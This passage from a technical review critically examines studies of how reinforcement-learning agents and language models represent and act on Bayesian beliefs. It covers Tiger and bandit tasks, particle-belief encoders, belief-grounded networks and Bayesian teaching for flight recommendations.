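| Stationary Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Stationary Tiger, 70% accuracy | 0.09 | 0.30 | 4.51 | 2.97 |
| Dynamic Tiger, 80% accuracy | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
| Oracle bandit | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |
| Latent goal cart | 2.35 | 0.24 | 30.51 | 13.16 |

The first two columns show that, in the changing bandits and the Tiger tasks, the belief was at least as easy to recover from RL² as from the predictive agent. This contradicts the simplest reading of the paper, that prediction makes the agent better informed about the hidden state. According to a caption in the paper, the predictive agent has the lowest dissimilarities in both directions on all the changing bandits, but these values don't support that. Prediction made the belief easier to recover only on the two-armed bandit, the oracle bandit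 and the cart.

The predictive agent does consistently better in the last two columns. The same holds for dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy, where the values are 7.10 for RL² and 2.30 for the predictive agent. The bottleneck of RL² therefore contains more information besides the belief. In most of these tasks, the predictive agent's representation is cleaner but not more informative.

Some of the information RL² adds to the belief may be useful to it. Actor-critic training requires estimating the remaining return, which depends on how many steps are left. In Tiger and the changing bandits, the belief contains no information about time, so a bottleneck that tracks time cannot match the belief exactly. The predictive agent does not need to track time, because the odds of the next observation are the same early and late in an episode. The T-maze networks of Lambrechts and colleagues likewise tracked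 their position to estimate value. An experimenter could test this explanation by adding the time step to the belief before fitting the reverse map.

Comparing agents in this direction also assumes that their bottlenecks are on a common scale. Mikulik and colleagues rescaled the states before measuring the error. Kuo and colleagues say they follow the same procedure but do not mention rescaling. Without it, an agent could lower its error just by having smaller numbers in its bottleneck.

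The recurrent layers matched the belief much less closely than the bottlenecks did, and predicting observations did not reliably improve the match. On the two-armed bandit, the reverse dissimilarity was 0.11 for RL²'s recurrent layer and 0.21 for the predictive agent's. Yet on the changing bandits and Tiger, replacing a recurrent state with one translated from the belief generally changed the return about as little as the same replacement in the bottleneck. The extra detail in the recurrent states seems harmless for choosing actions, at least on histories that the Bayes-optimal agent produces.

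### Why predicting the next step can be enough

In most of these tasks, predicting one step ahead requires nearly the full belief, though this is not true in general. In dynamic Tiger with 80% accuracy, the probability that the next growl comes from the left is 0.26 + 0.48b. Each belief b gives a different prediction, so a correct prediction determines b. The predicted payout of each arm of the oracle bandit likewise determines the probability that the arm is the target. Training a network to predict accurately is then almost as direct as training it on the belief itself.

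In the two-armed bandit, by contrast, an untried arm and an arm with five successes in ten pulls both have a 50% chance of succeeding on the next pull. The optimal policy distinguishes them because the agent has much more to learn about the untried arm. The prediction networks do not need this distinction, and the policy gradient cannot train the bottleneck to keep it. The predictive agent nevertheless approached the optimal return, and the four counts were easy to recover from its bottleneck, so it evidently kept some record of how often it had tried each arm. The one-step objective does not guarantee this, but predicting several steps ahead would, since a success on the untried arm raises the forecast for the following pull much more than a success on the other arm does.

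### Removing parts of the training

Kuo and colleagues ran two ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a method. In the first, they dropped the KL penalty. In the second, they let the actor-critic gradient, as well as the prediction loss, train the recurrent layer and bottleneck.

Without the penalty, the bottleneck was still easier to predict from the belief than it was for RL² in most settings. On the symmetric changing bandit, the reverse dissimilarity even fell from 1.09 to 0.45. Predicting observations alone therefore accounts for much of the cleaner representation.

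The penalty mattered most in the two settings where the agents' returns differed. On the oracle bandit, removing it raised the network-to-belief dissimilarity from 0.08 to 24.40, nearly four times the value for RL². On dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy, the difference in return after translating the network state into a belief rose from 2.05 to 27.92 (again in hundredths). The main text reports the ablation only for the version with 80% accuracy, where this difference rose by 1.11. Kuo and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to predictive learning, but in the settings that best support their case, the improvement also depended on the penalty.

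Adding the actor-critic gradient did not help overall. It made the bottleneck harder to predict from the belief in eight of the nine settings with complete figures, though often by less than the variation between training runs. The exception was the two-armed bandit, where all four dissimilarities fell slightly. A gradient from reward should help most there, because the counts already contain the time step and the policy needs a measure of confidence that next-step prediction can leave out.

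A further ablation, giving RL² the same noisy bottleneck and KL penalty but no prediction networks, would separate the effects of prediction and compression more cleanly. If its bottleneck resembled the belief equally well, compression would explain the result, and if not, the case for prediction would be much stronger. Kuo and colleagues report no such agent. They did vary the bottleneck size from 1 to 32 on the oracle bandit, and the dissimilarities stayed low at every size above 2, so the agent does not need a bottleneck carefully fitted to the task.

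### Do better beliefs transfer to new tasks?

Kuo and colleagues also claim that better representations lead to better generalization. In one test, agents trained on dynamic Tiger with 70% accuracy played the version with 80% accuracy without further training. The predictive agent's mean return was −15.94 and RL²'s was −25.56. In the other test, agents trained first on oracle bandits whose target was always among arms 1 to 5, then on bandits whose target was among arms 6 to 10. The predictive agent learned the new targets much faster.

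Both tests use the tasks on which RL² had already performed poorly. It had not learned to play the 70% version of dynamic Tiger well, so its poor result on the 80% version may just carry over from training. Training on the 80% version and testing on the 70% version would avoid this problem, because both agents reached nearly the optimal return with 80% accuracy. Stationary Tiger would also work, in either direction.

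The predictive agent's average score of −15.94 in the first test is about what an agent could achieve by ignoring the growls. Each listening step has a reward of −1, so with discounting an agent that never opened a door would score −15.7 over 30 steps and −17.4 over 40.

Kuo and colleagues nevertheless describe the score as near-optimal. That depends on whether the tiger can move after the agent chooses a door but before the door opens, which they do not specify in their account of the task. If it can, even an agent that knew where the tiger had been would find the treasure only 90% of the time. Its expected reward would be 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening, so no policy could do better than listening throughout. If the door opens before the tiger can move, an agent could listen three times, open the opposite door if all three growls agreed, and then start again. This crude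 rule would earn about −5 on average over 30 steps, so −15.94 would be well short of the optimum.

The paper's general definition of reward suggests that the door opens before the tiger moves, but the description of −15.94 as near-optimal fits the tiger moving first. If the tiger moves first, listening throughout is also optimal in the 70% version. RL² would then have fallen short on that task because it opened doors when it should have kept listening, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it tracked the tiger.

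This test is also hard to use for judging beliefs, because an agent that had perfectly learned Bayes' rule for 70% accuracy would have the wrong belief when growls are 80% accurate. After one growl on the left, it would put the probability that the tiger is there at 0.70 instead of 0.80, and it would tend to wait too long before opening a door. To generalize well, the agent would need either to detect that the growls had become more reliable or to have a policy that tolerates the error. Training on a single accuracy gives it no reason to learn to detect the change.

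In the oracle test, the predictive agent keeps its prediction loss while it learns the new targets. This gives it a richer training signal than RL² in both phases, so it might learn the new targets faster even if nothing useful carried over from the first phase. A control agent trained on arms 6 to 10 from random weights would show how much the earlier training contributed. Freezing the recurrent layer and bottleneck after the first phase would test whether the existing representation was useful, although those layers would never have been trained on the oracle's answers for arms 6 to 10.

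Earlier work from the same group shows how much generalization can depend on the training tasks. In *Adaptive Learning Under Uncertainty With Variational Belief Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kuo, Hou and Walker (2024) trained a forerunner of the predictive agent on a two-armed bandit whose reward probabilities changed after blocks of trials. On test blocks averaging 40 trials, an agent trained on blocks averaging 20 did worse than one trained on blocks averaging 40. An agent trained on a mixture of blocks averaging 20 and 80 did about as well as the one trained on 40, although it had never trained on blocks with that average length. All the agents had the same design and learned by prediction, so the mixture of training tasks must explain the difference.

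The predictive agent generalized better in the two transfer tests, but these tests do not isolate its representation as the cause, because the agents also differ in training signal and in how well they had learned the original task. The ablated agents could be used to separate these factors, since some represent the belief less cleanly than the full version. If those agents matched the full version on the original task but transferred less well, and transfer worsened as the dissimilarity increased, the causal claim would have real support. Kuo and colleagues report no transfer results for the ablated agents.

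Kuo and colleagues note that they studied only POMDPs with tractable Bayes-optimal solutions and that larger state spaces will need more scalable methods of analysis. They tested only next-step prediction, and suggest combining predictions over several steps and time scales. They also call for a more comprehensive evaluation of generalization and for work on how agents can learn representations that generalize outside the training distribution.

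## A hidden integer: what agents do when they are handed the exact posterior

The networks described so far had to infer the belief themselves. An experimenter can remove that step by running the Bayes filter outside the agent and supplying the result as input. This rules out faulty inference, so an agent that acts badly either has not learned to read the belief or has not learned to choose a good action from it.

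### The Odd–Even task

*Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of presenting a belief to a policy. One of its eight tasks, Odd–Even, is a guessing game with an exact posterior. The environment picks a hidden integer from 1 to 50, all equally likely. At each of 30 steps, it shows the agent a reading from a bell curve around that integer, with a standard deviation of about 3.24. The reading always has the same parity as the hidden integer, so if the answer is 24, the agent may see 22 or 28 but never 25. After each reading, the agent guesses the integer and gets a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise.

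The guesses do not affect the readings, so the agent has nothing to plan. The best guess is always the posterior mode, the integer with the highest probability. The first reading rules out all 25 integers of the other parity, and later readings concentrate the probability on a few of the rest.

Gupta and colleagues score only steps 22 to 30. Over these steps, the posterior mode is right 88% of the time, repeating the last reading is right 26% of the time, and a random guess is right 2% of the time. The ceiling of 0.88 is easy to check. After 26 readings, their average has a standard error of 3.24/√26, or about 0.64. The remaining candidates are 2 apart, so the average is closest to the right one about 88% of the time. (The paper also puts the probability of the mode above 0.9 by step 21. That is too high as an average, because an exact posterior's mode is right as often as its probability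 indicates, and the same calculation gives about 0.84.)

The posterior mean is a less reliable guide to the hidden integer than the mode. Suppose the posterior puts probability 0.60 on 24 and 0.40 on 26. The mean is 24.8, which rounds to 25, an integer that the first reading already ruled out. According to the paper, rounding the mean gives an impossible integer in about a fifth of the scored steps.

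Adding the variance does not always help. A belief of 0.75 on 24 and 0.25 on 26 has a mean of 24.5 and a variance of 0.75, as does a belief of 0.25 on 23 and 0.75 on 25. A policy that receives only these two numbers has no basis for guessing 24 rather than 25.

### Ten inputs for the same policy

Gupta and colleagues store the belief as a set of weighted particles, here one for each integer. A set has no natural order, so they need an encoder to turn it into a fixed list of numbers for the policy. They kept the learning algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) and the policy network the same, and compared nine encoders:

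- two statistical summaries, one with the mean and covariance and the other with higher moments up to the eighth order;
- features from the cumulant-generating function K(t) = log Σᵢ wᵢ exp(t·xᵢ), where xᵢ is the position of a particle and wᵢ its weight, using either the values of K at 64 points t or its gradients there, with the points fixed or learned;
- three neural networks for sets. Deep Sets processes each particle separately and adds up the results, PointNet takes the maximum instead, and the Set Transformer lets the particles influence one another before combining them.

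A tenth agent received the last 30 raw readings instead of a belief. The table gives exact-match rates, and the cumulant features in it use learned points. In the last two columns, the encoder was first trained on beliefs, then kept fixed while the policy learned from reward.

| Input to the policy | Reward only | Encoder pretrained to reconstruct the particles | Encoder pretrained to output the posterior |
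|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance | 0.31 | – | – |
| Moments | 0.29 | – | – |
| Cumulant values | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Cumulant gradients | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Deep Sets | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| PointNet | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Set Transformer | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Last 30 readings | 0.26 | – | – |

With reward alone, no agent came near 0.88, although nine of the ten received a description of the exact posterior. The Set Transformer did worse than an agent that repeats the last reading.

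Lost information explains only part of this, because two of the agents had good enough inputs but their policies failed to learn how to use them. The agent with the mean and variance scored 0.31, but rounding the mean would be right about three quarters of the time. The agent with the raw readings did no better than the rule of repeating the last reading. It could have nearly matched the posterior mode by averaging the readings and guessing the nearest integer of the right parity.

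The last column supports the same diagnosis for the set networks. In this pretraining, each encoder learned to produce a code from which a single linear layer could recover the 50 probabilities. The targets came from the belief itself, so the encoder gained no outside information about the hidden integer. All three networks then reached 0.87, so they had been able to represent the posterior all along. Reward had been a poor training signal, since only about one guess in 50 is rewarded early in training.

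The comparison lacks a control policy that receives the 50 probabilities as a plain list and only has to pick the largest. If such a policy learned this easily from reward, the difficulty would lie mainly in encoding the belief as particles and decoding it again. Each pretrained encoder also comes from a single pretraining run, so the small error margins on the scores reflect only differences in policy training.

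### Larger tasks with less exact beliefs

The other seven tasks require movement, and most of their beliefs are approximations. In Car–Flag, a vehicle must find which end of a track carries the reward. A single hidden bit decides this, so only three beliefs are possible. In the three Ant Tag tasks, a simulated four-legged robot hunts a moving target, and a particle filter tracks the target with 100 particles. In the three beacon tasks, the agent searches for five survivors whose radios give noisy location signals. The particles in these tasks are new samples drawn at each step from the long-run distribution of the signals. Gupta and colleagues point out that this is not a posterior over the survivors' locations, which would sharpen as signals arrived.

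The table gives the best success rate for any encoder. For Beacon Sweep, it is the fraction of survivors the agent reached.

| Task | Source of the belief | Reward only | Pretrained on a task-specific target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car–Flag | One hidden bit | 1.00 | not run |
| Ant Tag | Particle filter | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Lantern Ant Tag (shorter sight) | Particle filter | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Hideout Ant Tag (target in one of two dens) | Particle filter | 0.75 | 0.77 |
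| Beacon Sweep (reach everyone) | Samples | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Faint Beacon (reach the one who transmits least) | Samples | 0.21 | 0.88 |
| Diffuse Beacon (reach the one with the noisiest signal) | Samples | 0.30 | 0.92 |

Faint and Diffuse Beacon gave the same result as Odd–Even. Agents trained on reward alone chose among the five survivors little better than at random, even though the particles contained enough information to identify the right one. Pretraining the encoder improved their choices, but the pretraining target here was the right survivor's true position relative to the agent, which the simulator supplied, so the pretraining nearly gave the encoder the answer.

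Pretraining hurt performance on Lantern Ant Tag, where the success rate of Deep Sets fell from 0.59 to 0.30. The pretraining target was a single point, the position of the hunted animal. An encoder that learns to output a best guess can discard the uncertainty the agent needs to decide where to search.

On Hideout Ant Tag, nearly all the encoders scored between 0.70 and 0.77. The target is in the nearer of its two dens with probability 0.74, so these agents may have learned to search only that den. Errors in the filter could also lower scores on the Ant Tag tasks, and without an exact belief one cannot separate them from the policy's errors. Odd–Even avoids this problem by giving agents the exact posterior.

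### When the true belief was the worse input

An earlier experiment had found something stranger. Nguyen, Daley and colleagues (2020), in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability*, compared agents that received the exact belief with agents that received only the history. One of the history agents, the Belief-Grounded Network, also had to reconstruct the belief during training. Its loss was

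L⁺ = L + H(b, b̂),

where L is the ordinary actor-critic loss, b the true belief, b̂ the network's reconstruction and H their cross-entropy. The cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions match. After training, the agent needs only the history, so a robot can run it without a Bayes filter.

The researchers began with four standard POMDPs. In two of them, a robot with very noisy sensors navigates corridors, and in the other two, a rover decides which rocks to sample. The table gives mean returns over ten training runs, with SARSOP, a planner that knows the full model, as an approximate upper reference.

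| Task | Hidden states | History only | History, trained to reconstruct the belief | True belief | SARSOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 57 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Hallway-2 | 89 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 257 | 7.79 | 14.14 | 13.94 | 17.75 |
| RockSample, 5 rocks | 807 | 6.23 | 14.71 | 15.22 | 19.20 |

The two kinds of belief training made no clear difference here. On RockSample, the agents with the true belief still scored about a fifth below the planner, and none of that shortfall can come from inference. Nguyen and colleagues describe these results as close to SARSOP's, but their scale sets a random agent at 0. Because random actions earn about −62 in this task, that scale makes the remaining gap look small.

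The results differed on three robot tasks in which a finger has to find objects by touch: grasping the top plate of a stack, pushing the right-hand one of two bumps, and grasping the larger of two bumps. The agent gets a reward of 1 only for completing the task. The Belief-Grounded Network had a perfect success rate on all three, and its policies also worked on a physical robot without further training. The agents given the true belief did significantly worse, although they still beat the agents given only the history.

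Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the rare rewards. An agent that learns from reward alone learns nothing until it happens to succeed, however good its input. The reconstruction loss gives feedback at every step, so the network already has useful features when it first receives a reward. They tested this by adding the same loss to the agent that received the belief, which closed about half of the gap. That agent was learning to reproduce its own input, so the loss can only have helped by shaping its features. They suspect the rest of the gap arises because a long list of probabilities is a poor format for learning. But the agents that receive the history also have a recurrent layer, which those that receive the belief lack, and the experiment does not separate the effect of this layer from that of the input format.

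Gupta and colleagues' results support part of this explanation. Agents given the same exact posterior scored from 0.22 to 0.87 depending on the encoder and its training, so a sufficient statistic can be hard to learn from. But the results do not support reconstruction as a general remedy. On Odd–Even, it raised the frozen Set Transformer's score from 0.22 to 0.62 but lowered PointNet's from 0.57 to 0.48, and it helped little on Faint and Diffuse Beacon. The study also did not repeat the original comparison, because none of its agents received the history and learned to reconstruct the belief.

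Ni, Eysenbach and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Recurrent Model-Free RL Can Be a Strong Baseline for Many POMDPs*, later found that careful choices of architecture and settings let ordinary recurrent agents outperform more specialized methods in 18 of 21 environments. Better tuning might therefore have narrowed the gap between the Belief-Grounded Network and the weaker agent that had only the history, but it would not explain why the true belief was the worse input.

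### Giving a language model the belief

The *Belief-State Engine*, whose results on Tiger appeared earlier, applies the same idea to a language model. At each step the model receives a fresh prompt with the Bayes filter's current probabilities in place of the history. Chattopadhayay and Halder prove that the combined agent is a valid policy on the belief MDP, because its choices depend on the history only through the belief, but their theorem does not guarantee that the policy is good.

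The Tiger results suggest that the model sometimes chose badly even when given the correct probability. A policy that always waits for a belief of 0.97 before opening a door fails in 3% of episodes. In the 25-episode run, the model failed four times, which would happen less than 1% of the time under that policy. It very likely opened some doors too early, at a belief of 0.85. The instructions may have contributed, because they asked for the highest immediate reward, which ignores the value of listening again.

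*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a more blatant form of the same failure. In a grid world, the language model gpt-oss-20b correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked by a wall and then moved that way. The paper gives three such cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common the problem is.

Chattopadhayay and Halder's other task is a simulated network of six computers, each either vulnerable or hardened, so there are 64 hidden states. Scanning a computer has a reward of −0.5 and flags it with probability 0.85 if it is vulnerable and 0.10 if it is hardened. A successful attack has a reward of 20 and a failed one has a reward of −5. The engine gives the model the probability that each computer is vulnerable. The comparison agents were the same two as in Tiger.

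| | Latest observation only | Belief in its own words | Belief-State Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean discounted return | −5.40 | 7.87 | −2.80 |
| Computers compromised, of 6 | 1.95 | 2.45 | 2.53 |
| Attacks that succeeded | 10.7% | 15.8% | 13.6% |
| Tokens per episode | 16,680 | 17,443 | 23,010 |

The 95% intervals for the returns overlap heavily, so the exact filter did not demonstrably improve them here. The model with its own written belief had the highest average return.

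A flaw in the observation model may be partly responsible. The filter treats the outcome of an attack as uninformative, so after one positive scan, the probability that a computer is vulnerable stays at 0.89 however often attacks on it fail. Each prompt starts afresh, so the model has no other record of the failures. The success rate implies roughly 19 attacks per episode on six computers, so most attacks must have been repeats. The posterior in this task is therefore exact for the scans but not for the whole history.

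All three agents also did badly in absolute terms. Before any scan, an attack has an expected reward of 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 5 = 7.5. If attacks on vulnerable computers always succeed, which the paper does not state outright, an agent could earn about 39 on average without tracking beliefs, by attacking each computer once and then waiting.

Chattopadhayay and Halder also checked whether each agent acted the same way after different histories that lead to the same belief. The engine was more consistent than the model given the written belief. The model given only the latest observation was the most consistent, but an agent that ignores most of the evidence can easily be consistent.

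### The cost of a known model

The filter needs the complete transition and observation models. In Tiger, an experimenter can write these down in a few lines, but the attack task shows that errors are easy to make even when the task's designers supply the model. Chattopadhayay and Halder acknowledge that none of their guarantees hold if the model is wrong. When the model is uncertain, they suggest treating its unknown parameters as part of the hidden state. The filter then has to track many more possibilities, and the exact calculation soon becomes infeasible.

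*Position* (2026) argues for Bayesian control of systems built from several AI agents, but concedes a related objection. The controller's observations are messages from other agents, and the Bayesian approach may only move the difficulty into specifying how probable each message would be under each hypothesis. For Tiger's growls, that probability is 0.85 by construction, but nobody knows it for a paragraph of text.

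*Agent-BRACE* (2026) avoids the need for a known transition or observation model by training a language model to replace the filter. After each observation, this model rewrites a list of statements about the environment, each with a verbal label for its uncertainty. A separate policy model then chooses the action from that list instead of the full history. Because the belief is a learned approximation, a bad action may again come from a wrong belief rather than a poor choice by the policy, and distinguishing these causes requires an exact posterior from another source.

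## Flight recommendations: language models compared with and trained on a Bayesian assistant

An experimenter can compute an exact posterior for a conversation by limiting what there is to infer from it. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Communications*, 2026) does this with simulated travellers whose preferences are the hidden state.

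In each of five rounds, a language model acting as a booking assistant recommends one of three flights, and the user then reveals which flight they prefer. The flights differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The user has a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 for each feature and always picks the flight with the highest weighted sum, so a weight of −1 on price means a strong preference for cheap flights. There are 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible profiles, excluding the one in which every weight is 0. The user reveals the same choice whatever the model recommends, so the model does not need to plan ahead.

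### One update with two profiles

Suppose there are only two features and two equally likely profiles. User A has weights of −1 on price and −0.5 on duration, and user B has the reverse.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.55 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.85 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.80 | −0.85 |

The Bayesian assistant is a program that tracks the exact posterior. It averages each weight over that posterior and recommends the flight that scores best with those averages. Here both average weights are −0.75, and Flight 2 scores best at −0.675. If the user then picks Flight 1, the likelihood of that choice is 1 under A and 0 under B, so the posterior probability of A rises from 0.50 to 1. The recommendation was wrong, but no evidence available beforehand could have improved it.

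In the full task, each profile starts with a probability of 1/624. Every choice eliminates the profiles that are inconsistent with it, and the rest stay equally likely. Three flights divide the profiles into at most three groups, so on average at least a third of them, or 208, remain after the first choice.

This assistant does not always achieve the highest possible accuracy, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as the best performance one could expect from any system. Suppose it assigns probability 0.60 to the user having a weight of −0.5 on price and 0.40 to a weight of 1. The average weight is +0.1, so the assistant recommends an expensive flight, even though there is a 60% chance that the user will pick a cheap one. The belief itself is also slightly off when two flights tie, because the user then picks at random. The likelihood should be one half, but the paper's formula allows only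 0 or 1.

### What the models recommended

After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the models on 100 new sets of flights without giving feedback. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Assistant | After the first round | After the fifth round |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
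| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 |

Five of the eight models gained three points or less from four more rounds of evidence. Llama 3 70B gained 13 points, more than the human participants did. The 720 participants advised only 48 of the 624 users. They were scored on the recommendations they made during the rounds, so their last recommendation followed four revealed choices instead of five.

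Gemma 2 9B did not improve noticeably with 30 rounds, with step-by-step reasoning or with flights described as plain numbers. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, a summary of the work, that untrained models often fall back on heuristics such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. The original paper's evidence for this is mixed. Before any interaction, Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned towards cheap flights, but Gemma 2 9B mostly expected users to have no preference about price. The paper's example of always picking the cheapest flight comes from human participants.

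### What the models stated

To separate errors of belief from errors of choice, Qiu and colleagues asked each model for its beliefs in a side branch of the conversation, so that the question could not affect later rounds. For example, the user asked the model to rate the user's preference for price on a scale of 1 to 5. For the open models, the researchers read off the probability of each of the five digits as the next word. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to write out percentages. The researchers then applied the Bayesian assistant's decision rule to these beliefs and scored the resulting recommendations.

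Asking about each feature separately loses the connections between them. In the example with A and B, a model with the correct belief would assign a probability of 0.5 to each of the two possible weights for price, and likewise for duration. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.25 for a user with weights of −1 on both features, although the example has no such user. This does not affect the recommendation, which depends only on the average weights. But a direct measure of distance from the posterior would penalize the model for missing connections it was never asked about.

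By this test, the untrained models generally did not make full use of their stated beliefs when recommending flights. Recommendations derived from Gemma 2 9B's stated beliefs were 48% accurate, compared with 37% for its own recommendations, and the two agreed on only 46% of the flight sets. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the accuracies were 57% and 51%. The human participants' stated beliefs showed no such advantage, with accuracies of 45% and 47%.

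Gemma recommended flights poorly even when it didn't have to do the inference itself. When Qiu and colleagues wrote the exact posterior into the prompt, its recommendations were right 38% of the time, almost the same as without it. Chattopadhayay and Halder's model also acted badly on correct probabilities, but in Tiger it had to weigh the value of listening again, whereas Gemma only had to score three flights. The beliefs Gemma stated after reading the posterior supported just 62% accuracy, compared with 81% for the posterior itself.

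A more direct comparison measures how much each choice raises the probability of the user's true profile. The exact posterior rises more when the choice is more informative. Gemma's stated beliefs followed this pattern only weakly. They followed it better after fine-tuning, but the most informative choices had no more effect than moderately informative ones.

### Training on guesses and training on answers

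Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned three of the smaller models on 6,240 simulated conversations, ten for each profile. In oracle teaching, the assistant in these conversations always recommends the flight that the user prefers. In Bayesian teaching, it recommends the Bayesian assistant's choice, which is wrong about 40% of the time over the five rounds. The table gives final-round accuracy in percent.

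| Model | Trained on | Flights, recommended directly | Flights, from stated beliefs | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | nothing further | 37 | 48 | 37 | 54 |
| | correct answers | 61 | 64 | 53 | 61 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 76 | 72 | 66 | 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | nothing further | 38 | 47 | 41 | 59 |
| | correct answers | 62 | 66 | 56 | 63 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 75 | 72 | 65 | 70 |
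| Qwen 2.5 7B | nothing further | 37 | 34 | 36 | 43 |
| | correct answers | 53 | 36 | 48 | 66 |
| | Bayesian guesses | 68 | 36 | 59 | 69 |

On flights, training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses beat training on the correct answers by 13 to 15 points in all three models. This result shows that the models can handle new flights, but it doesn't test them on new kinds of user, because every user profile appears in the training conversations.

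A model learns more from the Bayesian assistant's guesses, even though some are wrong, than from correct answers. With unlimited data it probably would not, because training on correct answers would lead it to the true probabilities, as it did the coin-flip networks, and picking the most probable choice is the most accurate policy. With limited data, correct answers are harder to learn from because each one depends partly on facts about the user that the conversation has not yet revealed. In the example with A and B, the correct answer after exactly the same history is Flight 1 for half of the users and Flight 2 for the other half. The model has to average out this variation over many conversations that are similar but never identical. The Bayesian guess has already averaged it out and, after the first round, depends almost entirely on the history, so the model can learn the rule from far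 fewer examples. Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from adding more training conversations, which counts somewhat against this account, though they do not specify which kind of teaching they extended.

The format of the conversations may also contribute. In oracle teaching the assistant is never wrong, so the model never sees a user correct the assistant. The model could learn to infer preferences from the assistant's past recommendations, which always match the user's choices in training but often differ from them in testing. The Bayesian conversations contain many corrections. An experimenter could separate this effect from the quality of the guesses by keeping the Bayesian conversations as context and training the model to output the correct answer in each round.

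Qiu and colleagues ran two other controls on Gemma. In the first, they replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, and final accuracy was only 45%. Mistakes alone therefore do not explain the benefit of training on the Bayesian assistant. This control includes corrections, but the random answers also damage the training signal, so it does not settle the question about format. In the second, they gave the Bayesian assistant a prior that did not match the simulated users. Accuracy fell from 76% to 71% with Gemma's own prior and to 66% with the opposite of that prior. Both are above the 61% from training on correct answers.

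Stating a belief and acting on it turned out to be partly separate skills. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the profile that the Bayesian assistant considered most probable, recommendations derived from its stated beliefs were 79% accurate, but the recommendations it made itself were only 55% accurate. Training it both to state the profile and to recommend flights brought these figures to 79% and 78%. After Bayesian teaching, Qwen showed the opposite pattern. It recommended the right flight 68% of the time, but its stated beliefs were barely better than chance, so an evaluation based on those alone would have missed nearly everything it had learned.

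### Beliefs inside the fine-tuned models

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) searched the activations of the same fine-tuned models for the belief. Two of the original researchers took part, so this is not an independent replication. In the fifth round, the Gemma model trained on guesses agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the one trained on answers 69%.

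Linear decoders recovered the posterior for each feature more accurately from the model trained on guesses than from the model trained on answers. The average KL divergence from the exact belief was 0.25 for the first and 0.40 for the second, compared with about 0.66 for a uniform distribution. Decoders did little better than the uniform distribution on the original Gemma, whereas in the bandit experiments untrained networks scored nearly as well as trained ones.

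Tsvilodub and colleagues also ran an intervention, which most of the earlier decoding experiments lacked. They collected average activations from 500 conversations that pointed to a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights, and blended them into the model's activations in new conversations. They then checked whether the model's recommendation changed exactly when the same altered belief would change the Bayesian assistant's. A model unaffected by the intervention would score about 0.50. The model trained on guesses scored 0.77 and the one trained on answers 0.52. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

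The researchers suggest that the model trained on answers does not use the beliefs it encodes, but they chose the intervention's layers and positions to suit the model trained on guesses. When they gave the first model activations from the second, its score rose to 0.61, so it can respond to some extent to a belief at those positions.

Feeding the decoded beliefs into the exact decision rule raised agreement with the Bayesian assistant from 84% to 86% for the model trained on guesses and from 69% to 78% for the one trained on answers. The first model therefore uses nearly all the belief information that a linear decoder can recover from it, and most of its remaining errors seem to come from the beliefs themselves. The second model loses more agreement when it turns its beliefs into recommendations.

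Tsvilodub and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Neither paper tests a model released in 2026, and Qiu and colleagues leave open whether Bayesian teaching would help larger models or those trained to reason in words before they answer. The low scores of the untrained models are therefore weak evidence about current systems.

### Shopping without a posterior

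Only training requires the exact posterior, so Qiu and colleagues could test the flight-trained models on other tasks. The hotel task has the same structure as the flight task but different features, and the Bayesian assistant again reaches 81%. The web shopping task uses descriptions of real products, and users want, for example, a machine-washable shirt in size XL. The researchers considered the possible preferences too numerous and too hard to specify to calculate an exact posterior.

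Bayesian teaching on flights improved final accuracy in web shopping by 11 to 26 points. It also beat oracle teaching for all three models, although for Qwen the difference was small and not statistically significant. The comparison with oracle teaching is more informative because both kinds of training teach a model to read lists of options and answer in the right form, so those skills cannot easily explain the difference in accuracy.

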